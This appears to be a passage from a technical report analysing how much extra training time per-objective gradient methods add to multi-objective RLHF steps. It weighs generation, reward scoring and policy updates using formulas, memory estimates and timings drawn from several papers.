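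A rough calculation shows how much one long response can slow generation. Suppose eight H100s generate 512 responses with the 8-billion-parameter model, 64 on each GPU. The responses average 500 tokens, but the longest has 4,000. At the assumed speed, the arithmetic would take 1.3 seconds for generation and 3.8 seconds for the update. Generation nevertheless takes at least 19 seconds, because the GPU producing the longest response has to read the weights 4,000 times in a row. Splitting the model over several GPUs lowers that minimum, unlike sharing the responses among more GPUs, because each GPU then has fewer weights to read. However, the GPUs have to exchange results at every layer.

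Part of this time is avoidable. Zhang and colleagues reduced the idle share of generation capacity from 74 per cent to less than 6 per cent by grouping responses of similar length and updating on the short ones first. Such improvements shorten the step but not the update, so each extra backward pass adds proportionally more to the step's time.

### How long scoring takes

Rule-based checks can take almost no time. In the first stage of the Cantonese training, computing the rewards took 0.003 hours over 150 steps, or about 0.07 seconds per step. This was 0.1% of the 8B model's total time.

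Reward models take longer, but they can process all the tokens of a finished response at once, as an update does. How much arithmetic this takes depends on their size relative to the policy, as the table shows for two reward models in the step counted above.

| Size of each reward model | Scoring, per token | Share of the step's arithmetic | An extra backward pass adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| One tenth of the policy | 0.4P | 3% | 32% |
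| Same as the policy | 4P | 25% | 25% |
| Ten times the policy | 40P | 77% | 8% |

When generation is slow, scoring probably takes a smaller share of the time than of the arithmetic. The log-probability phase of the Cantonese runs provides an estimate of scoring time, because passing every response through the policy and the reference model takes as much arithmetic as scoring it with two reward models of that size. This phase took 0.44 hours for the 8B model and 1.12 hours for the 30B model. If scoring added the same amount of time to each run, it would take up about 14 per cent of the new total for the 8B model and 22 per cent for the 30B model.

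*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) gives a similar order of magnitude for PPO with a 70-billion-parameter policy on 64 GPUs. A step with 128 responses of 512 tokens takes 50 to 75 seconds, of which generation takes 30 to 45, scoring 5 to 8, and four update passes 8 to 12. Scoring is about a tenth of the step. These ranges look more like planning estimates than timings of an actual run. If the reward model also had 70 billion parameters and used all 64 GPUs at the speed assumed earlier, its arithmetic would take less than half a second. Scoring could still take 5 to 8 seconds if the reward model runs on only a few of the GPUs, or if loading it and moving data take most of the time.

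A language model that acts as a judge works like a reward model if it only outputs a score. It can be much slower if it first writes a critique, because it has to generate text one token at a time, with the same memory limits and stragglers as the policy. A judge of the policy's size that wrote critiques as long as the responses could take about as long as the policy took to generate them. Gholipour and colleagues warn that judges, and programs that test generated code in a sandbox, can delay a step.

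Generation is therefore the main reason that generating and scoring responses often take up most of an RLHF step. Scoring can take up most of the step on its own when the reward models are much larger than the policy, when judges write at length, or when checks depend on slow software. It is usually a minor part when it uses rules or reward models no larger than the policy.

### When the update is the bottleneck

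The update can also take longer than generation, as it did for the 30B Cantonese model. Xu, Savani and colleagues (2025), in *Not All Rollouts are Useful*, argue that this can happen whenever a program generates many short responses at once. They trained Qwen2.5-3B on school-level maths problems with eight A100 GPUs. Raising the number of responses per GPU from 8 to 512 cut the generation time per token by a factor of 21, so 64 times as many responses of similar length took about three times as long to generate.

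The update couldn't benefit in the same way because it ran out of memory beyond 32 responses per GPU. The program then had to process the batch in smaller pieces, which slowed training sharply.

Their remedy is to generate many responses and train on only a subset whose rewards vary as much as possible. In two experiments with full fine-tuning, on models of 3 and 7 billion parameters, they generated 512 responses per prompt and trained on 128. They reached nearly the peak accuracy of ordinary GRPO, 1.7 times as fast as ordinary GRPO did. If the whole gain came from the smaller update, the update must have taken about 55 per cent of the original step. The true share may be lower, because the comparison runs also generated their responses in batches a quarter as large, which makes generation less efficient. The choice of responses may also have changed how much the model learned per step.

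Xu and colleagues propose a way to make updates more efficient, and their choice of workload may also have affected their results, but in the opposite direction. They tested the method with sequences of at most 2,048 tokens, where updates take a relatively large share of the time. Their results are good evidence that generation doesn't always take most of the time, but they don't show how often updates do.

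Training on fewer responses would also reduce the computation needed for separate gradients. If the program in the earlier count computes log-probabilities and updates the policy for only a quarter of the responses, the total falls from 16P to 8.5P per generated token. An extra backward pass falls from 4P to 1P, so it adds 12 per cent instead of 25. With several objectives, though, the program would have to choose the responses carefully. For example, those that differ most in total reward may hardly differ in safety, and would then provide little information about the direction of the safety gradient.

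## How much smaller should the overhead be in RLHF, and do measurements agree?

The relative overhead of extra gradients in RLHF should equal the overhead in supervised training multiplied by the update share, which is the fraction of the step's time that the policy update takes when the objectives are scalarised. If the update takes a fifth of the step, the relative overhead should be a fifth of that in supervised training. The few available measurements agree only in part. Timings in two papers imply overheads of roughly 50 to 70 per cent for two or three extra gradients, well below supervised levels. A third paper measured 159 to 189 per cent for two extra gradients, almost as much as in supervised training.

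### From the premises to a formula

Generation and scoring take the same time regardless of the number of gradients, so computing separate gradients repeats work only in the policy update. Each extra gradient repeats a fraction f of that update, where f is about 2/3 if the objectives share a forward pass and 1 if they don't.

Let U be the time of a scalarised policy update and R the time of everything else in the step, including generation, scoring and log-probabilities. If a method computes m extra gradients, it adds m × f × U seconds, so

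$$\text{relative overhead} = \frac{m f U}{R + U} = m f u, \qquad u = \frac{U}{R+U}$$

In supervised training, R is close to zero and u is close to 1, so the overhead is about m × f. The overhead in RLHF can approach m × f but never exceed it.

The number of extra gradients, m, depends on how the method uses the K per-objective gradients. PCGrad and MGDA compute the update directly from them, whereas a scalarised step computes only one gradient, so m = K − 1. Other methods use the K gradients only to choose weights for the objectives, then run another backward pass on the weighted sum, so m = K.

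Suppose generation takes 70 seconds, scoring 10 and the update 20, with f = 2/3. The table compares this RLHF step with a supervised step that consists of the same 20-second update.

| Objectives | Use of the gradients | Added time | Overhead in RLHF | Overhead in supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | Forming the update | 13.3 s | 13% | 67% |
| 2 | Setting weights | 26.7 s | 27% | 133% |
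| 4 | Forming the update | 40 s | 40% | 200% |
| 4 | Setting weights | 53.3 s | 53% | 267% |

Separate backward passes for four objectives add 40 seconds to a training step in both RLHF and supervised multi-task training. That is a smaller percentage of the RLHF step, but a developer who rents GPUs by the hour pays for the same 40 seconds in both cases.

The formula leaves out the time to combine the gradients, which Cai and colleagues found to be negligible for models with 7 and 8 billion parameters. It also assumes that an extra pass runs as efficiently as an ordinary one, which may not be true if the additional gradients take up so much memory that the micro-batches have to be smaller.

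This argument is best read as a reconstruction, since no one seems to have published it in full. Gholipour and colleagues state its main premise, that rollout generation is a bottleneck that pre-training and supervised fine-tuning don't have. *MAdam* (2026) contains a small supervised example of the same arithmetic. Its method runs two extra backward passes per step, which added about 7 milliseconds on a benchmark with seven objectives, whether the underlying step used a weighted sum of the losses or CAGrad, a multi-gradient method. The percentage increase was smaller for CAGrad because its steps already took longer.

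He, Bi and colleagues (2026) conclude the opposite about RLHF in *SAW*, calling the overhead of gradient-based weighting prohibitive for online reinforcement learning at scale. They give the training cost of one such method as 1 + n times the ordinary cost, where n is the number of objectives. By the formula above, the factor is 1 + nfu, which reaches 1 + n only if the update takes up the whole step and each extra gradient takes as long as a full update.

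### Gradients that only set the weights

The method that He and colleagues had in mind comes from *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2025). Its main experiments trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with three objectives scored by simple rules: correct answers, short responses and clear step-by-step reasoning.

After generating and scoring a batch, the program computes the gradient $g_i$ of each objective and then its influence,

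$$I_i = g_i \cdot (g_1 + \dots + g_K)$$

The method multiplies each objective's weight by an exponential function of its influence and rescales the weights to sum to one. It then uses the new weights to sum the rewards and runs an ordinary scalarised update. Three objectives therefore need three extra gradients.

An objective's influence is the rate at which it would improve if the model followed the plain sum of the gradients. In the earlier example with one much longer gradient, the influences are −4 and 120, so the weight shifts towards the objective with the long gradient, whereas MGDA shifts it towards the one with the short gradient. Lu and colleagues see a long gradient as a sign that the model still has much to learn on that objective.

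To reduce the computation, Lu and colleagues used gradients from layers 10 to 25 only. A backward pass through Qwen3-8B's 36 layers starts at the output, so it must still go through the ten layers above layer 25, but it can stop at layer 10. If the program skips all unnecessary work, the pass takes about 2.3P operations per token instead of 4P. With a repeated forward pass, f is then about 0.72.

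Training took 24 hours on average on eight H200 GPUs. Lu and colleagues give no time for training with fixed weights, but their other method, which doesn't need separate gradients, took 14 hours on the same hardware with the same batch size and number of epochs. That method multiplies all the rewards by a single number, which depends on whether the latest model improves on the best combinations of scores found so far.

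The difference is 71 per cent. For three extra gradients with f = 0.72, this implies an update share of about a third, which is plausible for responses that mostly averaged between 600 and 900 tokens under GRPO. In supervised training, the same three gradients would have added 216 per cent. The comparison is rough because the 14-hour method tests the model on validation problems after every step. A plain run with fixed weights might have been faster, which would make the true overhead larger.

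With GRPO, the gradient-based weights matched the best accuracy of any fixed weighting, 83.6 per cent, with responses averaging 650 tokens instead of 831. Averaged over three reinforcement learning algorithms, runs with these weights also reached their best trade-offs in 6.1 fewer steps, a reduction of about 9 per cent. Each step takes 71 per cent longer, which far outweighs that reduction, so the reason to use the method has to be the quality of the final model.

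### A step that nearly tripled

He and colleagues timed the same kind of weighting against plain GRPO. They trained Qwen2.5-1.5B and Qwen2.5-3B to call software tools, with one reward for correct format and another for correct calls. They also timed their own method, SAW, which weights each objective by how much its scores vary within the batch and so needs no separate gradients. The table gives the average time per step on four A100 GPUs.

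| Method | 1.5B model | 3B model |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO with equal weights | 69.5 s | 119.3 s |
| GRPO with gradient-based weights | 179.8 s (+159%) | 344.4 s (+189%) |
| GRPO with SAW | 70.1 s (+1%) | 122.4 s (+3%) |

He and colleagues count two extra forward and backward passes per step, so m = 2 and f = 1. The overheads then imply update shares of 0.79 and 0.94. They also rule out a shared forward pass, because with f = 2/3 the update would have to take longer than the whole step.

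Each extra gradient took about 55 seconds for the smaller model and 113 seconds for the larger one, which has twice as many parameters. Time should grow this way if each gradient requires a full pass over the batch. But if an ordinary update took as long as an extra gradient, the rest of the step, including generating responses, took 14 seconds for the smaller model and only 7 for the larger one. It is very unlikely that the larger model generated its responses in half the time.

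Recording the old log-probabilities makes the problem worse, because it adds a forward pass to the step. Programs built on verl, the framework He and colleagues used, usually run this pass, which takes 2P operations per token. An update takes about 8P, because they used activation recomputation. If they ran the extra pass, the update took at most about 80 per cent of the step, even if generation took no time. For the 3B model, an extra gradient must then have taken at least 18 per cent longer than an ordinary update.

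An update share of well over half is still quite possible in these runs. The prompts, which list the available tools, could be up to 2,048 tokens long, while responses were limited to 1,024. Long prompts add more to the update than to generation, because the update usually runs the prompt through both a forward and a backward pass for every response, whereas a generation engine reads it in one parallel forward pass and can reuse the result for all four responses to the same prompt. Each step had 2,048 responses, enough to keep the GPUs well occupied during generation, and the responses were scored by rules rather than a reward model.

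The update's share of the time can vary widely between runs. *A Snapshot of Influence* (2025) reports a round of RLHF with PPO that took 88 seconds, including 1.6 seconds to generate and score responses. When a data-selection method discarded about half of the training data, the round took 45 seconds, so the update must have taken nearly all the time.

In two papers that used a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the update took a much smaller share of training time. *Learning as Reasoning Unfolds* (2026) reports that generation takes at least half of GRPO's training time once batches are large enough, and *SRT* (2026) reports that it takes an average of 65 per cent across four algorithms. Both papers propose ways to reduce generation time, and their workloads may have had longer responses. If the update also took half of the step in He and colleagues' run, each extra gradient took about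 1.6 times as long as an ordinary update.

The most likely explanation is therefore that the update takes up a large share of each training step and the implementation is inefficient. He et al. point out that gradient-based weighting needs custom code to collect gradients across devices, which could easily slow the extra passes. They were also timing a rival to their own method, so they had little reason to optimise it. They don't report how long each phase of the step takes, so their timings can't separate the two causes.

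Some of the overhead comes from the method's design. If the program had stored the full gradients for each mini-batch and built the update from them, it would have needed one extra gradient instead of two. At the measured speed, the overhead would then have been about 79 per cent for the smaller model and 94 per cent for the larger one.

He and colleagues also compared the quality of the trained models. They tested each weighting method with GRPO and with GDPO, a variant that *GDPO* (2026) introduces. GRPO adds the rewards before normalising them, so when it compares two responses, the winner can get the same advantage whether it wins on both rewards or only one. GDPO normalises each reward separately before adding them, which preserves the difference. The tool-calling scores below are percentages, and the summarisation scores are out of 20.

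| Task, model and algorithm | Equal weights | Gradient-based weights | SAW |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 1.5B, GRPO | 32.55 | 33.41 | 33.53 |
| Tool calling, 1.5B, GDPO | 33.82 | 33.93 | 34.02 |
| Tool calling, 3B, GRPO | 36.27 | 35.60 | 36.35 |
| Tool calling, 3B, GDPO | 35.58 | 36.43 | 36.62 |
| Summarisation, 1.5B, GRPO | 18.20 | 18.76 | 18.80 |
| Summarisation, 1.5B, GDPO | 18.80 | 18.94 | 19.07 |

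Gradient-based weights beat equal weights in five of the six comparisons, and SAW slightly beat both in all six. Most of SAW's leads over the gradient-based weights are under 0.2 points, and He and colleagues don't report how much the results vary between training runs, so this is weak evidence that SAW produces better models. But SAW only has to match the gradient-based weights to be preferable, because it adds 1 to 3 per cent to the step and they add 159 per cent or more.

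### A step with a published breakdown

Fang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) do give a timing breakdown in *ORPG*. They trained Qwen3-4B with two pairs of objectives: helpfulness and safety, and correctness and brevity in answers to maths problems. Their method builds the update from a full gradient for each objective. The timings are for a maths run on eight H200 GPUs with a limit of 8,000 tokens per response.

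| Phase | Seconds per step |
|---|---|
| Generating rollouts | 211.1 |
| Updating the policy | 474.4 |
| Old log-probabilities | 48.6 |
| Reference log-probabilities | 46.4 |
| Advantages | 2.4 |
| Sending new weights to the generation engine | 3.9 |
| Whole step | 788.9 |

Fang and colleagues warn that the timers may overlap or nest. But the phases add up to 786.8 seconds, only 2.1 seconds less than the whole step, so any overlap is probably small.

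The update took 60 per cent of the step, but the formula can't use that figure as its update share, because the 474.4 seconds already include the extra gradients. The program computes one gradient for each of the two objectives and a third for a regulariser, a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. A scalarised update would add the penalty to the loss and compute a single gradient. Fang and colleagues didn't time such an update, but its time can be estimated by assuming that the three gradients take up all of the measured update time.

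| | Repeated forward pass (f = 1) | Shared forward pass (f = 2/3) |
|---|---|---|
| Scalarised update | 158 s | 203 s |
| Scalarised step | 473 s | 518 s |
| Update share | 0.33 | 0.39 |
| Time added by two extra gradients | 316 s | 271 s |
| Relative overhead | 67% | 52% |
| Same gradients in supervised training | 200% | 133% |

The log-probability timings provide a check on both estimates of the scalarised update. One forward pass over the batch took about 47 seconds. An ordinary update takes three to four times as much arithmetic, so it should take between 140 and 190 seconds. Both estimates are close to this range.

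Half of the maths run's overhead comes from the regulariser, which the helpfulness and safety runs didn't use. Without it, the overhead would have been 26 to 33 per cent. With it, the extra gradients took 7.5 to 8.8 of the run's 21.9 hours. An actual GRPO run might save even more time, because models trained with GRPO ended up writing responses about 40 per cent shorter.

### What the separate gradients achieved

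When two gradients conflict, ORPG projects them, as PCGrad does. In the maths runs it changes only the gradient for length, because correctness has priority. When the gradients don't conflict, ORPG reduces the difference in their magnitudes. For example, if one gradient is ten times as large as the other and the angle between them is 60 degrees, they contribute to a plain sum in a ratio of 10 to 1, and ORPG with its default settings reduces this to about 8 to 1.

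Fang and colleagues also trained models with the plain sum of the two gradients and with projection alone. The safety and helpfulness scores below are averages over three test sets, and maths accuracy is an average over five.

| Method | Helpfulness | Harmlessness | Maths accuracy | Tokens per maths response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 5.11 | 6.41 | 60.7% | 1,568 |
| GDPO | 5.17 | 6.44 | 59.3% | 1,392 |
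| Plain sum of the gradients | 5.19 | 6.70 | 66.0% | 2,400 |
| Projection only | 5.21 | 6.71 | 66.2% | 2,448 |
| ORPG | 5.59 | 6.90 | 66.7% | 2,554 |

ORPG beat GRPO by 6 percentage points in maths, but the plain sum, which doesn't need separate backward passes, accounts for more than 5 of them. Most of the gain in maths must therefore come from the way Fang and colleagues construct the objectives. They reward brevity only by comparing correct responses with one another, so a wrong answer gets no reward for being short.

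Their plain sum also differs from ordinary scalarisation because they clip each objective separately. Suppose a token's probability has risen by 30 per cent since generation, which is past the clipping limit, and its advantages are +1 for helpfulness and −0.5 for safety. Scalarisation combines them into +0.5, and clipping then removes the token from the gradient. With separate clipping, only the helpfulness term disappears, and the safety term still makes the token less likely. The two clipped terms can be added before a single backward pass. (Lu and colleagues avoided the issue by widening the clipping range until it had practically no effect.)

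ORPG's advantage in maths also depends on the limit on response length. When Fang and colleagues cut responses off at 2,048 tokens, GRPO reached 51.1 per cent accuracy and ORPG 47.0. ORPG was ahead only at the full limit of 8,192 tokens. Even then, it was only 1.1 points more accurate than the untrained starting model, though its responses were 19 per cent shorter.

The separate gradients made more difference to helpfulness and safety. ORPG scored 0.40 points higher than the plain sum for helpfulness and 0.21 higher for harmlessness, and both differences were several times the variation between training runs. The same reward models appear to have provided both the training rewards and the test scores, so some of the gain may be specific to those models.

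Nearly all of ORPG's gain over the plain sum came from adjusting the lengths of gradients that did not conflict. In the runs with projection alone, Fang and colleagues recorded no conflicts, so the method computed separate gradients at every step and then added them.

That adjustment is equivalent to changing the objectives' weights. In the example with gradients 60 degrees apart, reducing the ratio from 10:1 to about 8:1 changes the update's direction just as giving the objective with the shorter gradient about 24 per cent more weight would. Fang and colleagues compared ORPG with sums that weighted both objectives equally, but not with sums whose weights they had tuned. A well-chosen fixed weight might have achieved much of the improvement with one backward pass per update, though finding it could take several training runs.

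## Do longer responses make the extra passes relatively cheaper?

Longer responses usually reduce the relative overhead of separate gradients, because generation time tends to grow faster than update time, which lowers the update share u. Each pass still takes more computation, since a long response needs more arithmetic per token and may need so much memory that the program has to recompute its forward pass. The relative overhead can rise when responses become too long for the available memory, or when typical responses lengthen but the longest ones don't.

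### Generation at 16,000 tokens and beyond

*History Rhymes* reports some of the highest shares of time spent on rollouts. The team trained 32-billion-parameter models on maths and on code, using GRPO and the veRL framework. With a limit of 16,000 tokens per response, rollouts took 91 per cent of the time for maths and 84 per cent for code. With a limit of 32,000 or more, they took over 95 per cent.

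The update took at most the remainder, which also included computing the rewards. The table gives the largest relative overhead possible at each share for a method that builds its update directly from the K gradients.

| Run | Update share, at most | K = 2, f = 2/3 | K = 2, f = 1 | K = 4, f = 2/3 | K = 4, f = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, limit of 16,000 | 9% | 6% | 9% | 18% | 27% |
| Code, limit of 16,000 | 16% | 11% | 16% | 32% | 48% |
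| Limit of 32,000 or more | 5% | 3% | 5% | 10% | 15% |

In supervised training, four objectives would add 200 to 300 per cent. Nobody timed separate gradients in these runs, so the overheads are calculations.

Model size doesn't explain such high shares, since Gholipour and colleagues also used a 32-billion-parameter model but measured 49 per cent, or 58 per cent when they lengthened the responses. Zhao and colleagues isolate the effect of length better, because they got their range of 64 to 82 per cent by raising the response-length limit while keeping the model, GPUs and batch size the same.

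### Memory for a shared forward pass

A program can share a forward pass only if its activations fit in memory. Korthikanti, Casper and colleagues (2022), in *Reducing Activation Recomputation in Large Transformer Models*, estimate that each layer stores

$$sbh\left(34 + \frac{5as}{h}\right)\ \text{bytes}$$

where s is the number of tokens in each response, b the number of responses in the micro-batch, h the number of activations that represent each token between layers, and a the number of attention heads, which compare tokens in parallel. The second term covers the comparisons of every token with every other, so it grows with the square of the length.

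For Llama-3.1-8B, with 32 layers, 32 heads and h = 4,096, one response of 8,000 tokens would take about 360 GB of memory. Flash attention removes nine tenths of that by working through the comparisons in small tiles without storing them all. The remaining memory grows in proportion to length, as the table shows. These figures are approximate because Llama's layers differ slightly from those the formula assumes.

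| Response length | All activations | Layer inputs only | One copy of the logits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 4.5 GB | 0.3 GB | 0.5 GB |
| 8,000 | 36 GB | 2.1 GB | 4.1 GB |
| 16,000 | 71 GB | 4.2 GB | 8.2 GB |
| 32,000 | 143 GB | 8.4 GB | 16 GB |

The logits are the model's scores for each of the 128,256 tokens in its vocabulary, at every position. *Arctic Long Sequence Training* (Bekman, Rajbhandari and colleagues, 2025) notes that computing the loss takes two copies of them. The paper counts 18 bytes per parameter for the weights, gradients and optimiser data, or 18 GB per GPU when eight GPUs share them. On 80 GB GPUs, that leaves room for the activations and logits of about 11,000 tokens.

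When several shorter responses don't fit in memory together, the program can use smaller micro-batches. This adds little time if each response is long enough to keep the GPU busy. In *StreamBP*, Luo, Li and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-4B on long sequences and found that backpropagation took only 5 per cent longer per sequence when they processed one sequence at a time instead of four.

When even a single response doesn't fit in memory, the usual solution is activation recomputation, which stores only the layer inputs in the table. An extra gradient then takes 50 per cent more arithmetic, but f rises only from 2/3 to 3/4 because the ordinary update also takes more.

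Timings by Korthikanti and colleagues agree fairly well with these fractions. For one layer of a 22-billion-parameter model, the forward pass took 7.7 milliseconds and the backward pass 11.9, so f was 0.61. With recomputation, the backward pass took 19.5 milliseconds and f was 0.72.

Many RLHF runs need to recompute activations at lengths well below 11,000 tokens. On one 80 GB GPU, Luo and colleagues could train Qwen3-4B with GRPO on sequences of up to 900 tokens without recomputation and 8,500 with it. They computed the loss over a whole group of responses at once, which took more memory. In a run that already recomputes activations, f is already 3/4, and longer responses don't raise it further.

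The worst case is a response that just fits in memory when the objectives are scalarised but not when the program also has to store extra gradients. Scalarised training then takes 6P operations per token, while two separate gradients with recomputation take 14P, so the second gradient adds 1.33 times as many operations as the entire scalarised update. This should be rare for the 8-billion-parameter model, because another gradient takes 2 GB per GPU, enough for the activations and logits of fewer than 400 tokens.

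### Alternatives to repeating the forward pass

Several GPUs can split one response. In Bekman and colleagues' method, each GPU processes a slice of the text. Attention needs the whole text, so at each layer the GPUs exchange data to give each one every token for a few of the attention heads, then exchange the results back. Eight GPUs would need about 9 GB each for the activations of a 16,000-token response, which makes a shared forward pass possible again.

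The GPUs can't overlap these exchanges with computation, and each backward pass has to reverse them. With a shared forward pass, an extra gradient therefore adds half the communication of an ordinary update but a larger fraction of its arithmetic, so splitting the response shouldn't raise f.

Propagating all K gradients through each layer together, which lowers f to 1/2, needs little extra memory. For a 16,000-token response, the gradient passed between layers takes only 131 MB per objective. But standard training software runs the backward passes one after another, so developers would have to write the combined backward pass themselves.

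### The quadratic cost of attention

Even with enough memory, longer responses take more arithmetic per token. Korthikanti and colleagues count $24sh^2 + 4s^2h$ operations for one response in the forward pass of a layer, and twice as many in the backward pass. The $4s^2h$ term comes from attention, and an efficient program can halve it because a language model compares each token only with earlier ones.

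For Llama-3.1-8B, the halved attention term adds about 2 per cent to the arithmetic of a 1,000-token response, 13 per cent at 8,000 tokens, 26 per cent at 16,000 and 52 per cent at 32,000. Each extra gradient needs more arithmetic in the same proportion, so f hardly changes.

Luo and colleagues measured a steeper rise with Qwen3-4B, a smaller model in which attention takes up a larger share of the computation. Backpropagation with recomputation took 2.5 seconds for 6,000 tokens and 24.3 seconds for 24,000, nearly ten times as long for four times the text. That implementation also compared each token with later tokens, although the model doesn't use those comparisons. StreamBP, their own method, skips most of them, and its time rose from 2.6 to 21.2 seconds.

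Attention also slows generation, and it adds more time there than in the update. Llama-3.1-8B reads an average of about 1 GB of cached keys and values for each new token in a 16,000-token response, which takes an H100 about 0.31 milliseconds. In the update, attention adds 12.6 billion operations per token, which take 0.03 milliseconds at the speed assumed earlier. Both times grow in proportion to response length, so the time added to generation stays about ten times the time added to the update.

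### Both effects in one estimate

The next table combines these figures for Llama-3.1-8B on H100s. It assumes that all responses have the same length, each GPU generates as many at once as fit in its memory, and the program recomputes activations above 11,000 tokens. It leaves out scoring and log-probabilities. Including them would lower every update share.

| Response length | Generation, per token | Update, per token | Update share | Time added per response by one extra gradient | Relative overhead |
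|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.04 ms | 0.12 ms | 75% | 0.08 s | 50% |
| 4,000 | 0.12 ms | 0.13 ms | 52% | 0.34 s | 35% |
| 8,000 | 0.23 ms | 0.14 ms | 37% | 0.72 s | 24% |
| 16,000 | 0.47 ms | 0.20 ms | 30% | 2.4 s | 23% |
| 32,000 | 0.94 ms | 0.24 ms | 21% | 5.9 s | 15% |

When responses are 32 times as long, the extra gradient takes about 70 times as long to compute, but its relative overhead falls from 50 to 15 per cent because generation time grows even faster. Each response's cache grows with its length, so generating each token requires reading more data, and fewer responses fit in memory at once.

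The overhead is nearly the same at 8,000 and 16,000 tokens because recomputation begins between those lengths. At 11,000 tokens, recomputation raises the overhead from 20 to 28 per cent, about the same as for 6,500-token responses without recomputation. The relative overhead of the extra passes therefore falls as responses get longer on either side of the memory limit, but rises when they cross it.

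### Why a high limit isn't enough

In real runs, the limit affects only the longest responses. Generation can't finish until they do, whereas update time depends mainly on the total number of tokens. Updates therefore take a small share of the time when one response is very long compared with the total text in the batch.

The average response can be far shorter than the token limit. In a maths run in *History Rhymes*, the average grew from 1,000 to 10,000 tokens over 320 steps, while the limit stayed at 16,000. Zhang and colleagues found that 80 per cent of a batch of 512 responses ended within 3,000 tokens, when the limit was 4,000. Fang and colleagues set a limit of 8,000 tokens for maths, but rollouts took only about 27 per cent of the step time.

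A few long responses can still make generation slow. In tests by Zhao and colleagues, 2.2 per cent of responses exceeded 16,000 tokens, or about three in a batch of 128. With the model split over pairs of A40 GPUs, generating the next token took 24.4 milliseconds when all 128 responses were in progress and still took 15.4 when only one was. Depending on the length limit, the program spent between 46 and 82 per cent of generation time on the last response alone. *History Rhymes* describes a similar problem on 64 GPUs, where the first GPU to finish was idle for about 76 per cent of the rollout phase.

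Larger batches make this wait a smaller share of the total time. In the earlier example of 512 responses on eight H100s, generation took at least 19 seconds and the update took 3.8, so the update share was at most 17 per cent. With 4,096 responses of similar lengths, the update would take about 30 seconds, but generation could still take only about 19 if the GPUs could generate all the responses at once. The update share could then reach about 60 per cent.

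Faster generation also raises the relative overhead of an extra pass. Zhao and colleagues spread the model over more GPUs once only a few responses were still being generated. With Llama-3.1-8B and a limit of 24,000 tokens on eight H100s, this cut generation from 134 to 88 seconds, while the rest of the step stayed at about 38 seconds. The update's maximum share of step time therefore rose from 22 to 30 per cent, and the upper bound on the overhead of one extra gradient with f = 3/4 rose from 17 to 23 per cent.

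*History Rhymes* takes draft tokens from previous responses to the same prompt. The model checks several of them in one forward pass, so it reads its weights once rather than once per token. This made rollouts up to 1.86 times as fast with a limit of 8,000 tokens. The same speed-up in the 16,000-token maths run would raise the largest possible update share from 9 to 16 per cent.

Longer responses can also raise the overhead even if the engine and the batch stay the same. Suppose one response in each batch always reaches 16,000 tokens, while the average grows from 1,000 to 2,000. The update then takes about twice as long, but generation may take hardly any longer because the other responses still finish well before the longest one. The extra passes therefore take up a larger share of the training time as the model learns to write more.

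## What changes as the number of reward models grows?

Each reward model adds time to an RLHF step even when the objectives are scalarised, because the combined reward is the sum of all the models' scores. The relative overhead of separate gradients therefore grows more slowly with the number of objectives than it does in supervised training, and it stays below an upper limit. There is no such limit when quick rules or a single model can supply all the scores.

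### A baseline that grows with K

The earlier formula put everything outside the policy update into one quantity, R, but part of R depends on the number of objectives. Let G be the time for generation and any other work that stays the same for every K. Let m, which counted extra gradients before, now be the time that one reward model takes to score the batch. If the reward models run one after another, a scalarised step takes G + Km + U. A method that builds its update from the K gradients adds (K − 1)fU, so

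$$\text{overhead}(K) = \frac{(K-1)\,f\,U}{G + K m + U}$$

The derivative with respect to K is

$$\frac{f\,U\,(G + U + m)}{(G + K m + U)^2}$$

Each further objective raises the overhead, but by less than the one before. As K grows, the terms that don't depend on K become negligible, and the overhead approaches fU/m, the time for one extra gradient divided by the time for one reward model to score the batch.

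The table uses 70 seconds for generation, 20 for the update, 5 for each reward model and f = 2/3, so an extra gradient takes 13.3 seconds.

| K | Scalarised step | Time added | Overhead | Overhead if m is near 0 | Overhead in supervised training |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 s | 13 s | 13% | 15% | 67% |
| 4 | 110 s | 40 s | 36% | 44% | 200% |
| 8 | 130 s | 93 s | 72% | 104% | 467% |
| 16 | 170 s | 200 s | 118% | 222% | 1,000% |
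| 32 | 250 s | 413 s | 165% | 459% | 2,067% |
| Ceiling | | | 267% | none | none |

The overhead rises slowly toward its upper limit, reaching half of it only at 20 objectives. At two or four objectives, it makes little difference whether the scores come from reward models or from rules that take almost no time to run.

Slower reward models lower the ceiling on the percentage overhead, but they also make each step longer. If each reward model took 10 seconds instead of 5, the overhead at K = 8 would fall from 72 to 55 per cent, but the whole step would take 263 seconds instead of 223.

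Counting operations gives a similar ceiling. A reward model the size of the policy takes 2P operations per token, and an extra gradient with a shared forward pass takes 4P, so the ceiling is 200 per cent. It would be 2,000 per cent for reward models a tenth of the policy's size and 20 per cent for models ten times its size. Operation counts should predict this ratio better than they predict generation time, because scoring and backward passes both process finished responses in parallel. Some reward models used in practice are as large as the policy. Li and colleagues, for example, trained the 7-billion-parameter Mistral model with two reward models built on LLaMA-7B.

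### Different ways of scoring

The formula assumes the reward models run one at a time on the GPUs that also train the policy. Other arrangements change how scoring time grows with K, and some let the program score responses while still generating others. The baseline should include only the time the step spends waiting for scores. The next table uses the same generation and update times, with plausible assumed scoring times.

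| Source of the scores | Waiting time, K = 2 | Waiting time, K = 8 | Overhead, K = 2 | Overhead, K = 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward models taking turns | 10 s | 40 s | 13% | 72% |
| One reward model with several outputs | 5 s | 5 s | 14% | 98% |
| Reward models on their own GPUs, scoring during generation | near 0 | near 0 | 15% | 104% |
| Judge that handles 256 requests at once | 60 s | 240 s | 9% | 28% |
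| Judge that handles all requests at once | 30 s | 30 s | 11% | 78% |
| One run of tests on generated code | 20 s | 20 s | 12% | 85% |

A single reward model can score several qualities in one forward pass. Li, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Safe and Aligned Language Generation*, trained RoBERTa-base, a language model with about 125 million parameters, to rate politeness, meaningfulness, actionability and safety. They used the average of the four ratings to train policies of 0.5, 7 and 14 billion parameters. Rating another quality would add fewer than a thousand parameters to the last layer, so scoring time hardly depends on the number of qualities. For the larger policies, scoring also takes so little of the training time that overlapping it with other computation would save almost no time.

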